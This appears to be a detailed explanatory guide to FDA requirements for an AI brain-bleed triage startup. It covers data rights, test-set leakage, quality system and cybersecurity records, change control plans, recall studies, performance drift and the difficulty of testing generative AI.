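Abulibdeh and colleagues think the FDA should ask for much more evidence. They propose retrospective testing on diverse patients before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial after it at several centers, with at least 2,000 people, that measures patients' health. They argue that companies won't do this voluntarily, because investors value a startup for its clearance and insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not the devices help patients.

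A trial to show that the software saves lives would have to be very large. Suppose that 40% of patients with a brain bleed die and that faster reading would cut this to 37%, which would be an impressive result for a notification. To detect that difference with 80% power, a trial would need about 4,100 patients with a bleed in each group, or about 165,000 head CTs in total if 5% show one. A trial of 2,000 scans would contain about 100 bleeds, too few to detect the difference. The software might also be out of date by the end of the trial, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge, or the company might update it partway through, as Perimeter did.

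Outcome trials make more sense when the software replaces a clinician's judgment or determines treatment, and when the outcome is common enough to measure. For an alert that leaves the radiologist's reading unchanged, requiring an outcome trial before clearance would keep most small companies out and might still be inconclusive. But the FDA could ask for more than tests on stored scans. For example, it could have every triage company measure the time its alerts save, as Viz.ai did. CuraCloud instead reported that its software took an average of 43 seconds to process a scan, and mlHealth 360's published summary gives no time figure. Hospital systems already record when a scan arrives and when a radiologist opens it, so a company could compare waiting times before and after installation at a few hospitals for much less than an outcome trial would cost.

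## The data and engineering records a startup must build

Before running an accuracy study, the brain-bleed startup needs scans it can legally use, with labels that reviewers will trust. It also needs records showing how it designed, tested and secured the software. Both take a long time to build, and the startup can't recreate some of them later.

### Rights to patient data

Many medical AI companies begin with scans from a founder's own hospital. Higgins and Madai (2020), in *From Bit To Bedside*, warn that founders often learn too late that a hospital can't hand over the data it promised. Many clinicians don't know about the legal limits on sharing data for commercial use. Higgins and Madai advise founders to get clear evidence, before they form a team, that the data will be available and usable.

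The HIPAA privacy rule generally bars a hospital from giving a company identifiable records for product development, unless the patient authorizes it or a review board waives that requirement. A hospital can share records after removing identifying details. But if it also removes each patient's age, sex and race, or the make of scanner, the startup can't later show which patient groups or scanners it tested the software on. The startup's contract with the hospital should let it train a commercial product, retrain later versions, and keep the scans in case reviewers or inspectors ask about them years later.

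Higgins and Madai think clinical founders tend to overestimate their first data set, which usually comes from one hospital and has unnoticed biases. It is good enough to show that an idea works, but it often becomes redundant as the product changes. The startup can also rarely use the data it built the model on to prove that the finished product works.

### Hospitals, scanners and patients

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding FDA draft, is the agency's most detailed account of the data it wants. It draws on the FDA's reviews of earlier AI devices, so it is a reasonable guide to what reviewers already look for.

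The FDA worries that a model may learn to recognize something other than the medical condition. If the startup's scans with bleeds all came from a trauma center's scanner, and the normal ones all came from a different type of scanner at an outpatient clinic, the software could score well by telling the two scanners apart. The FDA gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler, which a model could learn to treat as a sign of melanoma. A test set with the same flaw wouldn't expose the problem, because the shortcut would work there too.

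The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals than the development data. It suggests that three or more geographically diverse US hospitals or health systems may be appropriate for testing, and that a mix of large academic and community hospitals gives a more representative sample. The FDA offers three as an example rather than a minimum, and mlHealth 360 used three US institutions. A startup that trains on scans from three hospitals and tests on scans from three others needs agreements with six hospitals, each with its own lawyers and privacy office.

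The startup should also record each patient's sex, age, race and ethnicity, along with the severity of the bleed and the equipment used. The FDA accepts that some archives lack these details, but wants the company to explain why and how it has controlled the resulting risk. A company needs enough patients to prove a separate result for a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If the startup advertised its software as especially accurate in patients over 80, it would need a large enough sample of them to support that.

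### Foreign, public and synthetic data

Foreign scans can be a cheap way to enlarge a training set, but the FDA cautions that they may bias the model if the patients, or the way doctors practice, differ from those in the United States. A company that uses foreign data in the final test should compare the foreign patients with American ones, including how common the disease is and how it usually appears. The FDA adds that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because they can be more sensitive to quirks in the data. A company that already sells abroad can therefore reuse much of its archive for training but should expect to buy American scans for the test.

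Public collections of labeled scans are useful for a proof of concept if the license allows commercial use. They make a poor final test because the startup's engineers, or the developers of the pretrained model they started from, may already have trained on them. This possible overlap is one reason to find out what data the pretrained model was trained on, which the FDA recommends that companies report.

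Synthetic data are artificial records, such as those made by simulation, that imitate real ones. The FDA doesn't rule them out, but it wants companies to explain fully how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose. The startup might use them to give its model more examples of a rare type of bleed. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy than real data, because a simulated bleed has only the features that its makers knew to include.

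### Qualified annotators

The startup needs one set of labels to train the model and another to serve as the reference standard for testing the finished product. It could reasonably hire general radiologists to label the thousands of training scans and save its neuroradiologists for the reference standard.

In both cases the FDA recommends that each annotator work without knowing what the others decided. The startup should document the annotators' expertise and instructions, how it settled disagreements, and how it handles wrong labels. For the test set, it should also report how much the experts disagreed. If it saved only the final label for each scan, it would have to pay the experts to read the scans again to calculate this. The experts also shouldn't see the software's result, since it might influence them to agree with it.

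### How a test set goes bad

In the December 2024 version of its guidance on planned changes, the FDA wrote that test data are "never shown to the algorithm during training", according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). Test data are easy to mix into training data with brain bleeds, because patients often have a second scan within a day or so to check whether the bleed has grown. If the startup divides its archive by scan instead of by patient, nearly identical images can end up in both sets.

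Such leakage can make a mediocre model look good. Suppose a model catches 80% of bleeds in new patients and is tested on 108 scans with a bleed. If 30 of those scans belong to patients in the training set, and the model flags all 30 because it has in effect memorized them, it will flag about 92 of the 108, for a measured sensitivity of about 86%.

**Repeated testing** causes a similar error even without leakage. In the study the startup planned earlier, the software had to flag at least 95 of 108 bleeds to show that its sensitivity was above 80%. If its true sensitivity is exactly 80%, one attempt has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the startup tests 20 versions with that sensitivity on the same scans and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. In practice the versions will share many mistakes, which lowers that chance.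 But engineers who study each failure before building the next version are fitting the model to those scans, which makes the final score less trustworthy.

The FDA recommends that companies write the study protocol and analysis plan before testing, hide the test data from developers, and justify any repeated test. A startup that retrains its model after a failed test will probably need new scans and expert readings. It can prepare by setting aside a second test set from the start. It can also have an outside firm hold the test data, much as IDx did for its eye-disease trial.

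The startup may remove duplicate or damaged scans from the training set, but it should process test scans only as the product would in a hospital. It should be especially careful with automatic quality checks. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One rejects more photographs as poor quality, so it looks more accurate, but some of the rejected photographs may just be difficult cases.

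Suppose the software rejects 8 of 108 brain scans with bleeds as too blurred and flags 90 of the other 100. A sensitivity of 90% on 100 scans would meet the 80% minimum. The FDA suggests checking the worst case by counting the rejected scans as misses, which would lower sensitivity to 83% and the lower confidence bound to about 75%.

### The quality system rules since February 2026

A quality system is a company's documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and maintaining its device. On February 2, 2026, the FDA began enforcing the Quality Management System Regulation, which replaces most of the agency's earlier requirements for these systems with ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device companies. The eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) applies the standard's design requirements to all Class II and Class III devices and to Class I devices that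 run on software. The law treats a device as adulterated if its maker breaks the rules, even if the device works well.

The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall. The new rules are more explicit about risk management, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). If the standard conflicts with US law, the law prevails. The change helps startups that want to sell in several countries, because many other regulators use the same standard.

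FDA inspectors can now also read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules let companies withhold, according to the agency's answers to common questions, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). They can also ask for records from before February 2026. A startup that set up its quality system under the old rules may find it useful to prepare a comparison showing that its existing documents meet the new rules. It may pay an outside body to certify that it meets ISO 13485, but the FDA doesn't require the certificate, and a certified company is still subject to inspection.

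The regulation does not cover companies that make only components, and software can be a component. If a startup builds on another firm's pretrained model, that firm may have no duties under it, but the startup still does because it makes the finished device.

The FDA generally doesn't check whether a company complies with its quality system rules when reviewing a 510(k). A startup could therefore get clearance with a weak quality system and fail an inspection after it has customers. Companies seeking premarket approval face this check earlier, as Perimeter did with Claire.

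### Design controls

Design controls are the part of a quality system that covers how a company turns an idea into a product. The FDA has enforced them since 1997. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, cites an agency study of voluntary recalls from 1983 to 1989, which concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of them. The study predates modern medical software and its conclusion is a judgment made in hindsight, but it explains why the FDA cares about how a company designed a device as well as how the device performs.

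The company first writes testable requirements, or inputs. In one of Tartal's examples, a team specifies that a portable device should weigh 3 pounds, plus or minus 1 kilogram, then notices the mixed units and corrects the tolerance to 1 pound. For the brain-bleed startup, "sends the alert within three minutes of receiving the scan" is a usable requirement, while "alerts the radiologist promptly" is too vague to test.

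The engineers then produce the design and the code, known as outputs, and colleagues review them at planned stages. Verification checks that the outputs meet the requirements, and validation checks that the product meets its intended use. Tartal summarizes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". Engineers can verify the three-minute alert with a timer. To validate the product, the startup has to show that the alerts are accurate and that radiologists can use them. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, but the FDA asks companies not to use the word that way in submissions.

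The startup also has to link each requirement to the risk it addresses and the test that checks it. The triage regulation requires a record of this kind, and the startup's might begin like this:

| Requirement | Risk if the software doesn't meet it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Send an alert within three minutes of receiving a scan | A patient with a bleed waits longer | Time the software at the busiest load a hospital would produce |
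| Refuse scans from unsupported scanners | The software gives a wrong result on unfamiliar images | Send it scans from several unsupported models |
| Warn the hospital if scans stop arriving | Staff assume that no alert means no bleed | Cut the connection and check that the warning appears |
| Flag more than 80% of bleeds | The software misses bleeds | Run the accuracy study on the separate test set |

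If an engineer later rewrites the code that receives scans, the table shows which tests the company needs to rerun. Without it, the company would have to guess which ones to rerun or rerun them all.

### Software and cybersecurity records

The FDA wants much of this paperwork in the submission. Its nonbinding June 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, sets two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced, depending on the software's risk. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, the recommended documents include a risk management file, requirements and design specifications, and a list of unresolved anomalies, meaning known bugs. The FDA said in a webinar that companies typically produce these records while developing software. Established device companies do, but a small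 team that ships new code every day may never have written a design specification.

The company also submits a history of the software's versions. For AI devices, the FDA wants the history to cover the model and any differences between the version the company tested and the one it will sell. Reviewers can then check that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test results. If the startup fixes a bug after its accuracy study, it must assess whether the fix could change the results.

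Cybersecurity requires its own records. The FDA reissued its guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on February 3, 2026. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the new version adds no technical requirements and mainly aligns the document with the new quality rules. Companies still need to test their defenses and write a threat model, which describes how an attacker could interfere with the device and what would stop them. The maker of a "cyber device", broadly one whose software can connect to the internet, must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components, including open-source code. If researchers announce a flaw in a widely used image-reading library, the startup can check this list and know the same day whether its product is affected.

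AI adds some unusual threats. An attacker could corrupt the training data (data poisoning) or subtly alter a scan so that the model misses a bleed. In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends tests including penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, in which engineers feed it malformed files. Fuzz testing matters for a product that automatically opens every scan a hospital sends it.

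### What the January 2025 draft would add

The draft would ask companies for a much fuller description of the model, including its architecture and features, how they trained it and how they chose the cutoff for an alert. The FDA writes that the description should "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This could be difficult for a startup whose engineers tried many settings and kept only the best model, since nobody may remember exactly how they produced it.

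Companies would also have to describe how they collected, cleaned, labeled and stored the scans, which ones they used at each stage of development, and how they tracked versions of the data set. They would report accuracy, with confidence intervals, by patient group, hospital and equipment, to reviewers and in the product's labeling.

The special controls for triage software already require much of what is in the draft. The draft would make more difference to device types with less demanding special controls.

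The draft has been pending since January 7, 2025. The FDA put it on the second-tier list for fiscal 2026, which covers documents the agency will publish if resources permit. On October 1, 2026, the FDA made finalizing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A final version is therefore likely by the fall of 2027 but not guaranteed, since one of the other final guidances on this year's priority lists is left over from last year's. A startup that is collecting data now should keep the records the draft describes, because doing so takes little effort at the time and a final version could be in place when the startup files.

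### What Sira Medical's founders learned

Sira Medical's software lets surgeons plan operations with three-dimensional images in an augmented-reality headset. It went through the same 510(k) process that AI products do, as a Class II device, though it isn't an AI product. *Understanding the FDA Process Is Critical for Young Companies* (Courtier and Beberman, 2025) describes what the process involved for founders who had never done it.

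Courtier and Beberman consider outside consultants a necessity and suggest finding them through earlier companies' FDA filings. The consultants typically help set up the quality system, which the founders found slow and "not inexpensive". Software developers will probably spend more time with the consultants than anyone else in the company, because developers have to document the requirements, the design, every revision and every known bug. Courtier and Beberman advise telling developers about this at the earliest stage of design.

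They also had to prepare for outside testing. Sira's founders say companies will likely need an independent firm to watch 15 or more clinicians use every part of the product. The clinicians may get no training beyond reading the manual once or twice, and some may never have worn a headset. Depending on the product, a startup may also need an optical laboratory to measure how clearly the headset displays images.

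Courtier and Beberman therefore recommend cutting any feature that the product doesn't strictly need. Every extra feature means another requirement to document, more hazards to assess and more tasks for the clinicians to complete. The brain-bleed startup, for example, might want to let each hospital choose how sensitive the alerts are. The FDA recommends reporting performance at each setting, including for subgroups. With three settings and 12 subgroups, the startup would have to produce and explain 36 sets of results, compared with 12 for a single fixed setting.

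This is one company's account, and the founders give no figures for cost or time. They succeeded, so their advice may miss what causes other companies to fail. Some of their work was specific to headsets. The brain-bleed startup may need less usability testing, since its users only receive an alert and open a scan. In its draft, the FDA reserves a full human-factors study for devices with critical tasks, meaning tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The startup would have to decide whether responding to an alert is a critical task.

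### Starting early or reconstructing records later

Higgins and Madai point out that most projects collapse before a pilot study, so setting up a quality system in the first months would usually be wasted effort. They find the timing harder to judge once the company begins building a real product. The paperwork slows down a team that is still working out what customers want, but auditing old work and changing habits late can be extremely expensive. They lean toward starting early, because the company will need these practices for as long as it sells the product, though they accept that some products suit a later start.

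Tartal recommends starting design controls once the company has shown that the idea is feasible. The FDA requires them before a clinical evaluation or a marketing submission, but a startup that waits until then will have to reconstruct much of its development history, and some records are far easier to reconstruct than others.

| Record | If the startup leaves it until late |
|---|---|
| List of software components | Easy, because tools can produce most of it from the code |
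| Requirements and design specifications | Slow, because engineers have to work backward from the code |
| Each annotator's separate readings | Expensive, because the experts have to read the scans again |
| Source of each scan and permission to use it | Often impossible if the hospital removed the identifying details and kept no key |
| Evidence that nobody trained on the test scans | Usually impossible, so the startup has to buy a new test set |

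The brain-bleed startup should therefore begin its data records with the first scan it receives. It needs little more than a log of each scan's source, license, scanner and patient details, and a locked folder for the test set. It can leave the requirements, design reviews and risk file until it has shown that the model works. If it writes a specification after running the tests the specification was supposed to guide, it should record the true date, because an inspector may compare the dates.

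## Updating and monitoring an authorized product

The FDA authorizes one version of a device, with the accuracy its maker measured and the uses on its label. A few months after clearance, the brain-bleed startup will have new training scans, requests from hospitals and a list of bugs. For each change it makes in response, the startup must decide whether the clearance still covers the product.

### Locked models, new versions and continuous learning

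A locked model stays the same after release until its maker replaces it. The maker can retrain the model, test it and release a new version, which is also locked. A continuously learning model adjusts itself to new scans while hospitals are using it, without a person approving each change.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the startup's software. If the model is locked, they can all run the version that the startup tested, but if it learns separately at each site, they may soon be running 100 different models, and the accuracy stated on the label may not apply to any of them.

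Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it suggests that companies limit how far the software can change itself and discuss such updates with reviewers first.

### When a change needs a new 510(k)

Under FDA regulations, a company needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use. A startup that retrains its model and raises sensitivity from 87% to 91% probably still needs a new 510(k), because retraining could also have made the software worse for some patients or scanners. If the startup built its product on another firm's model, an update from that firm would also be a change to the device.

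A security patch that leaves the alerts unchanged normally doesn't need a submission. The company decides this itself and records its reasons in its quality system, where an FDA inspector may later read them and disagree. Small edits can add up to a significant change, so the company should compare each release with both the previous release and the version the FDA cleared.

### The three parts of a change control plan

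With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA reviews a change before the company makes it. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The new version cites a different legal definition of AI but keeps the same structure for the plan.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the company expects to update the software and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the company can test. The agency generally accepts retraining to improve accuracy, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another model of scanner), and some changes for a subgroup of the patients already covered.

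The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the passing scores in advance. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one, because small losses in performance could otherwise add up across updates, as they could along a chain of predicates.

The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and how the tests control those risks. One such risk is that training on a new type of scan could make the model less accurate on the old types.

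A company can discuss a draft plan with the FDA in a Pre-Submission, but the plan takes effect only through a marketing authorization. If reviewers still object to the plan at the end of their review, the FDA may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan. A startup can therefore propose a plan without making its clearance depend on it, though reviewers' questions about the plan may take time.

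Improvements made under a plan don't raise the standard for competitors. By law, a company that cites the startup's software as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan.

### A specimen plan for a new scanner maker

Suppose the startup's clearance covers scanners from three makers, and hospitals with scanners from a fourth, Maker D, want to buy the software. A real plan would be much longer, but its core might look like this:

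| Part of the plan | What the startup commits to |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain the model once so that it also works on Maker D's scanners. The patients, the alert and the intended use stay the same, and every hospital gets the same version. |
| Training data | 2,000 Maker D scans from at least two hospitals |
| Test data | 137 Maker D scans with a bleed and 137 without, from at least three other US hospitals. An outside firm holds them, and three neuroradiologists read each scan separately. |
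| Passing score on Maker D scans | The software flags at least 119 of the 137 bleeds and leaves at least 119 of the other 137 scans unflagged. |
| Passing score on other scanners | On the original test set, neither sensitivity nor specificity is more than 5 points below the cleared version's, even at the lower confidence bound of the difference. |
| Rule for abandoning the update | If the new version misses any passing score, the startup records the failure and does not release it. It can repeat the test only if the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as damaged files. |
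| Release | The startup adds Maker D and the test results to the label, notifies hospitals and keeps the old version ready. |
| Check after release | If the software flags fewer than 40 of the first 50 bleeds that radiologists report on Maker D scans, the startup turns off alerts for those scanners. |
| Impact assessment | More hospitals can use the software. The main risks are missed bleeds on Maker D scans and lower accuracy on the others, and the plan tests for both. |

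If the software reads 119 of 137 scans correctly, the lower confidence bound is just above 80%, the minimum the startup used for its original study. That study needed 108 scans with a bleed for an 80% chance of passing on sensitivity. With another 108 scans without a bleed to test specificity, software that was truly 90% accurate on both measures would have only about a 64% chance of passing both tests. With 137 scans of each kind, the chance would be about 81%.

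The check after release is less precise because 50 bleeds is a small sample. If the true sensitivity on Maker D scans is 90%, the startup has about a 1% chance of turning off the alerts unnecessarily. If it is 75%, the check catches the problem about three times in four. At the assumed rate of one bleed in 20 head CTs, hospitals would have to scan about 1,000 patients on Maker D machines before the startup had 50 bleeds to check.

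A real update under a plan had looser limits. Fibresolve, which the FDA authorized in January 2024, analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, describes the second version, which added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the model's inputs. The plan required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure.

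The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The new version detected only three more of the 83 patients with the disease, so the gain in sensitivity could easily be chance, but the update met the plan's conditions. None of the 300 patients were in the training data, but the team already knew how the first version had performed on them. The FDA asks companies that reuse a test set how they will keep that knowledge from influencing the new model.

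### Changes that no plan can cover

By law, a device changed under a plan must keep its intended use. The FDA also generally expects the device's indications (the disease and patients named on the label) to stay the same.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples resembles the startup's product. Software flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, and the company's plan covers retraining and additional X-ray machines. The company then trains the software to also flag collapsed lungs. It needs a new submission even though the new function is as accurate as the old one. Likewise, the startup couldn't use a plan to add alerts for skull fractures and would have to file another 510(k).

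Retraining sometimes gives a product an ability the company didn't plan. In another FDA example, a company retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict when a patient will become unstable. Previously it could only detect instability as it began. The company can't advertise the new ability without a new submission.

A company can also lose the benefit of its plan by departing from the protocol. In one FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, so it likely needs a new submission. The startup would have the same problem if it replaced its neuroradiologists with general radiologists, and releasing an update without a new submission would generally make its device adulterated and misbranded. It should therefore specify the experts' qualifications in the plan and avoid naming individuals who might leave. Changing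 the plan itself usually requires a new submission too (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the plans specified how users would learn of changes. Of those, 70% used revised labeling or instructions and 30% used direct messages, so some radiologists may not notice that the model behind their alerts has changed.

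*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a newer count using FDA data through April 2026, found 170 devices with plans, 55 of them AI-enabled. Radiology devices made up 34 of the 55, and 22 of those 34 were cleared in 2025, so plans are becoming more common. Most cover retraining, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. One belongs to a triage product, a2z-Unified-Triage. According to the review, only three of the 34 public summaries described continuous monitoring after release, and none specified how much drift would trigger retraining.

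The counts conflict. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). If Dabek and colleagues' total of 43 were right, only 15 devices with plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 combined, but there were 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025 alone. Errors in the FDA's records may explain some of the difference. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match its published summaries. The agency also corrected its letters for two devices it had mistakenly cleared with a plan.

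Dabek and colleagues could not identify what keeps companies from using plans. Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* suggested that many might wait to see how others fared. Another likely reason is that a plan saves a company only the later submission and review. The company still has to collect the scans, pay the experts and pass the tests, as Harrison.ai complained when the FDA offered plans as an alternative to its exemption. It also has to know which changes it will want before it has many customers.

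### Complaints, reports and recalls

Companies that sell AI devices have the same basic duties after sale as other device makers, as AdvaMed's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) points out. A startup must record and evaluate complaints. It must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, if it learns that its software may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports, along with others from hospitals and clinicians, in its MAUDE database.

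If the startup corrects or withdraws its product to reduce a risk to health, it must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days. The agency may classify the action as a recall. A software recall often means installing a fixed version, so hospitals may have nothing to send back.

These rules are harder to apply to a wrong answer than to a broken part. At 90% sensitivity, the startup's software misses about five bleeds in every 1,000 head CTs. If a patient with a missed bleed waits for hours and dies, the startup probably has to file a report. If a radiologist opens the scan ten minutes later and the patient is unharmed, the miss may not count as a malfunction, because it is within the accuracy stated on the label. The FDA asks companies with a change plan how they will track diagnostic errors that don't qualify as adverse events. Hospitals may not tell the company about these errors unless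 it asks.

### Performance drift

Software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, a problem called performance drift. For example, a hospital might install new image-processing software on its scanners, or begin taking patients from a trauma center with different injuries. The startup would naturally monitor the number of alerts at each hospital, since it already has that figure, but this detects some problems much better than others.

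| Software's accuracy | Correct alerts per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As cleared (90% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Specificity falls to 85% | 45 | about 143 | about 188 |
| Sensitivity falls to 75% | about 38 | 95 | about 133 |

Radiologists would notice the extra false alarms and complain. The drop in sensitivity raises the number of missed bleeds from 5 to 12 or 13, but the total number of alerts hardly changes and could easily vary that much by chance. To detect the missed bleeds, the startup has to compare its alerts with the radiologists' final reports, which requires the hospital's permission and a secure connection to its records. The comparison can't reveal a bleed that both the software and the radiologist missed.

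No general FDA rule requires the maker of a cleared device to keep measuring its accuracy. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for monitoring drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The agency also took public comments until December 1, 2025, on how to measure AI devices in real use and what should trigger a response, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*.

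In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute think tank, Coleman (2025) argues that AI-specific surveillance should be reserved for devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, with the ordinary rules covering the rest. This would spare small companies needless work on low-risk products. But a locked model always gives the same answer for the same scan, and its performance can still drift when the scans change. Regulators would miss this problem if they counted only changing models as unpredictable.

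### What the recall studies found

The best-known evidence on what happens after clearance comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which Lee, Kramer and colleagues published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. In November 2024, they matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device as having no reported clinical validation, a test on stored data or a prospective trial.

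Recalls affected 60 devices (6.3%) in 182 events, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events.

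The study does not show that the missing validation caused the recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so some devices without reported validation may have had unpublished tests. They also left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls and had little follow-up time for newer devices. When one faulty component affected several devices, the study counted an event for each, so the 182 events are far from independent. Its adjustments did not separate software from equipment. A CT scanner with an AI feature can be recalled because of a mechanical fault, and large public companies make most of that equipment.

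A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), took that difference into account. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
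| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with equipment | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a study were recalled three times as often as those with one. The link was much weaker in a statistical model that included device type and reported problems. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Combining software with equipment was associated with a much larger increase, to 4.45 times the recall rate (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues' finding is a reason to suspect that poorly tested devices fail more often, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

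The 2.1% rate is more relevant to a startup that sells only software, but it is not fully reassuring. Someone has to notice a problem before a company can recall the product, and missed bleeds are easy to overlook.

### What this does to the release cycle

Many software companies release code every day. The brain-bleed startup can do this for some parts of its product, but how it releases each change depends on whether the change could affect the alerts.

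| Change | New 510(k)? | Main work before release |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the alerts unchanged | Normally no | Test it and record the decision |
| Retraining for Maker D under the plan | No | Pass the plan's tests and update the label |
| The same retraining without a plan | Probably yes | Run similar tests, then file and wait |
| Lower cutoff, to catch more bleeds | Probably yes, unless the plan covers it | Measure the extra false alarms |
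| Alerts for skull fractures | Yes | Collect scans and run a new accuracy study |
| An outline around the bleed | Yes, probably as a different device type | Probably run a reader study |

The startup's engineers should keep the model separate from the rest of the software, so they can change the login page without having to show that the alerts still work. They can train as many models as they like on their development data. But each model release under the specimen plan requires 274 new test scans and 822 expert readings, so they will probably save their improvements for one release a year and choose a single candidate for the final test.

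The startup should also settle on its likely updates before it files, because adding an update plan after clearance requires another submission. Support for more scanners is a good first choice, since the startup can list the major makers in advance and ask its first customers which machines they own.

Hospitals install updates at different speeds, so several versions may be in use at once. The startup should record the model's version with every result. If a hospital complains about a missed bleed, the startup can then rerun the scan on the same version and check whether a newer version would have caught it.

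## Generative AI and market entry before full proof

The brain-bleed software takes one kind of input, a head CT scan, and either sends an alert or doesn't, so testers can count its mistakes. Suppose the startup now adds an assistant that drafts a report on each scan and answers radiologists' questions about it. The assistant would use generative AI, a model that produces new text, images or other content. The FDA's usual review methods are much harder to apply to the assistant.

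### Why open-ended software is hard to test

A radiologist can ask the assistant almost anything, and it may word its answer differently each time. Several different reports on the same scan can be acceptable, so an expert panel can't settle the reference standard by voting "bleed" or "no bleed". Even if each statement in a 20-statement draft report has an independent 99% chance of being right, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one mistake. The startup would have to decide which mistakes matter, since putting a bleed on the wrong side of the brain is far worse than misdescribing a sinus.

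Detecting rare errors takes very large tests. If testers try 300 typical conversations and find no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations with no dangerous answers, and the result might not hold for a new version of the model.

The FDA has written that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Those methods rely on testing a representative sample, and generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that to be practical. The agency also worries about hallucinations, which are false outputs that look authentic, and about uncertainty over where a product's intended use ends. For example, a radiologist might ask an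 AI assistant whether a patient needs surgery, and the assistant might answer even though nobody reviewed it for that use.

### What the FDA has authorized

In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance of what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods, a law firm, linked the announcement to a clearance letter dated December 23, 2025. But in September 2026, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device.

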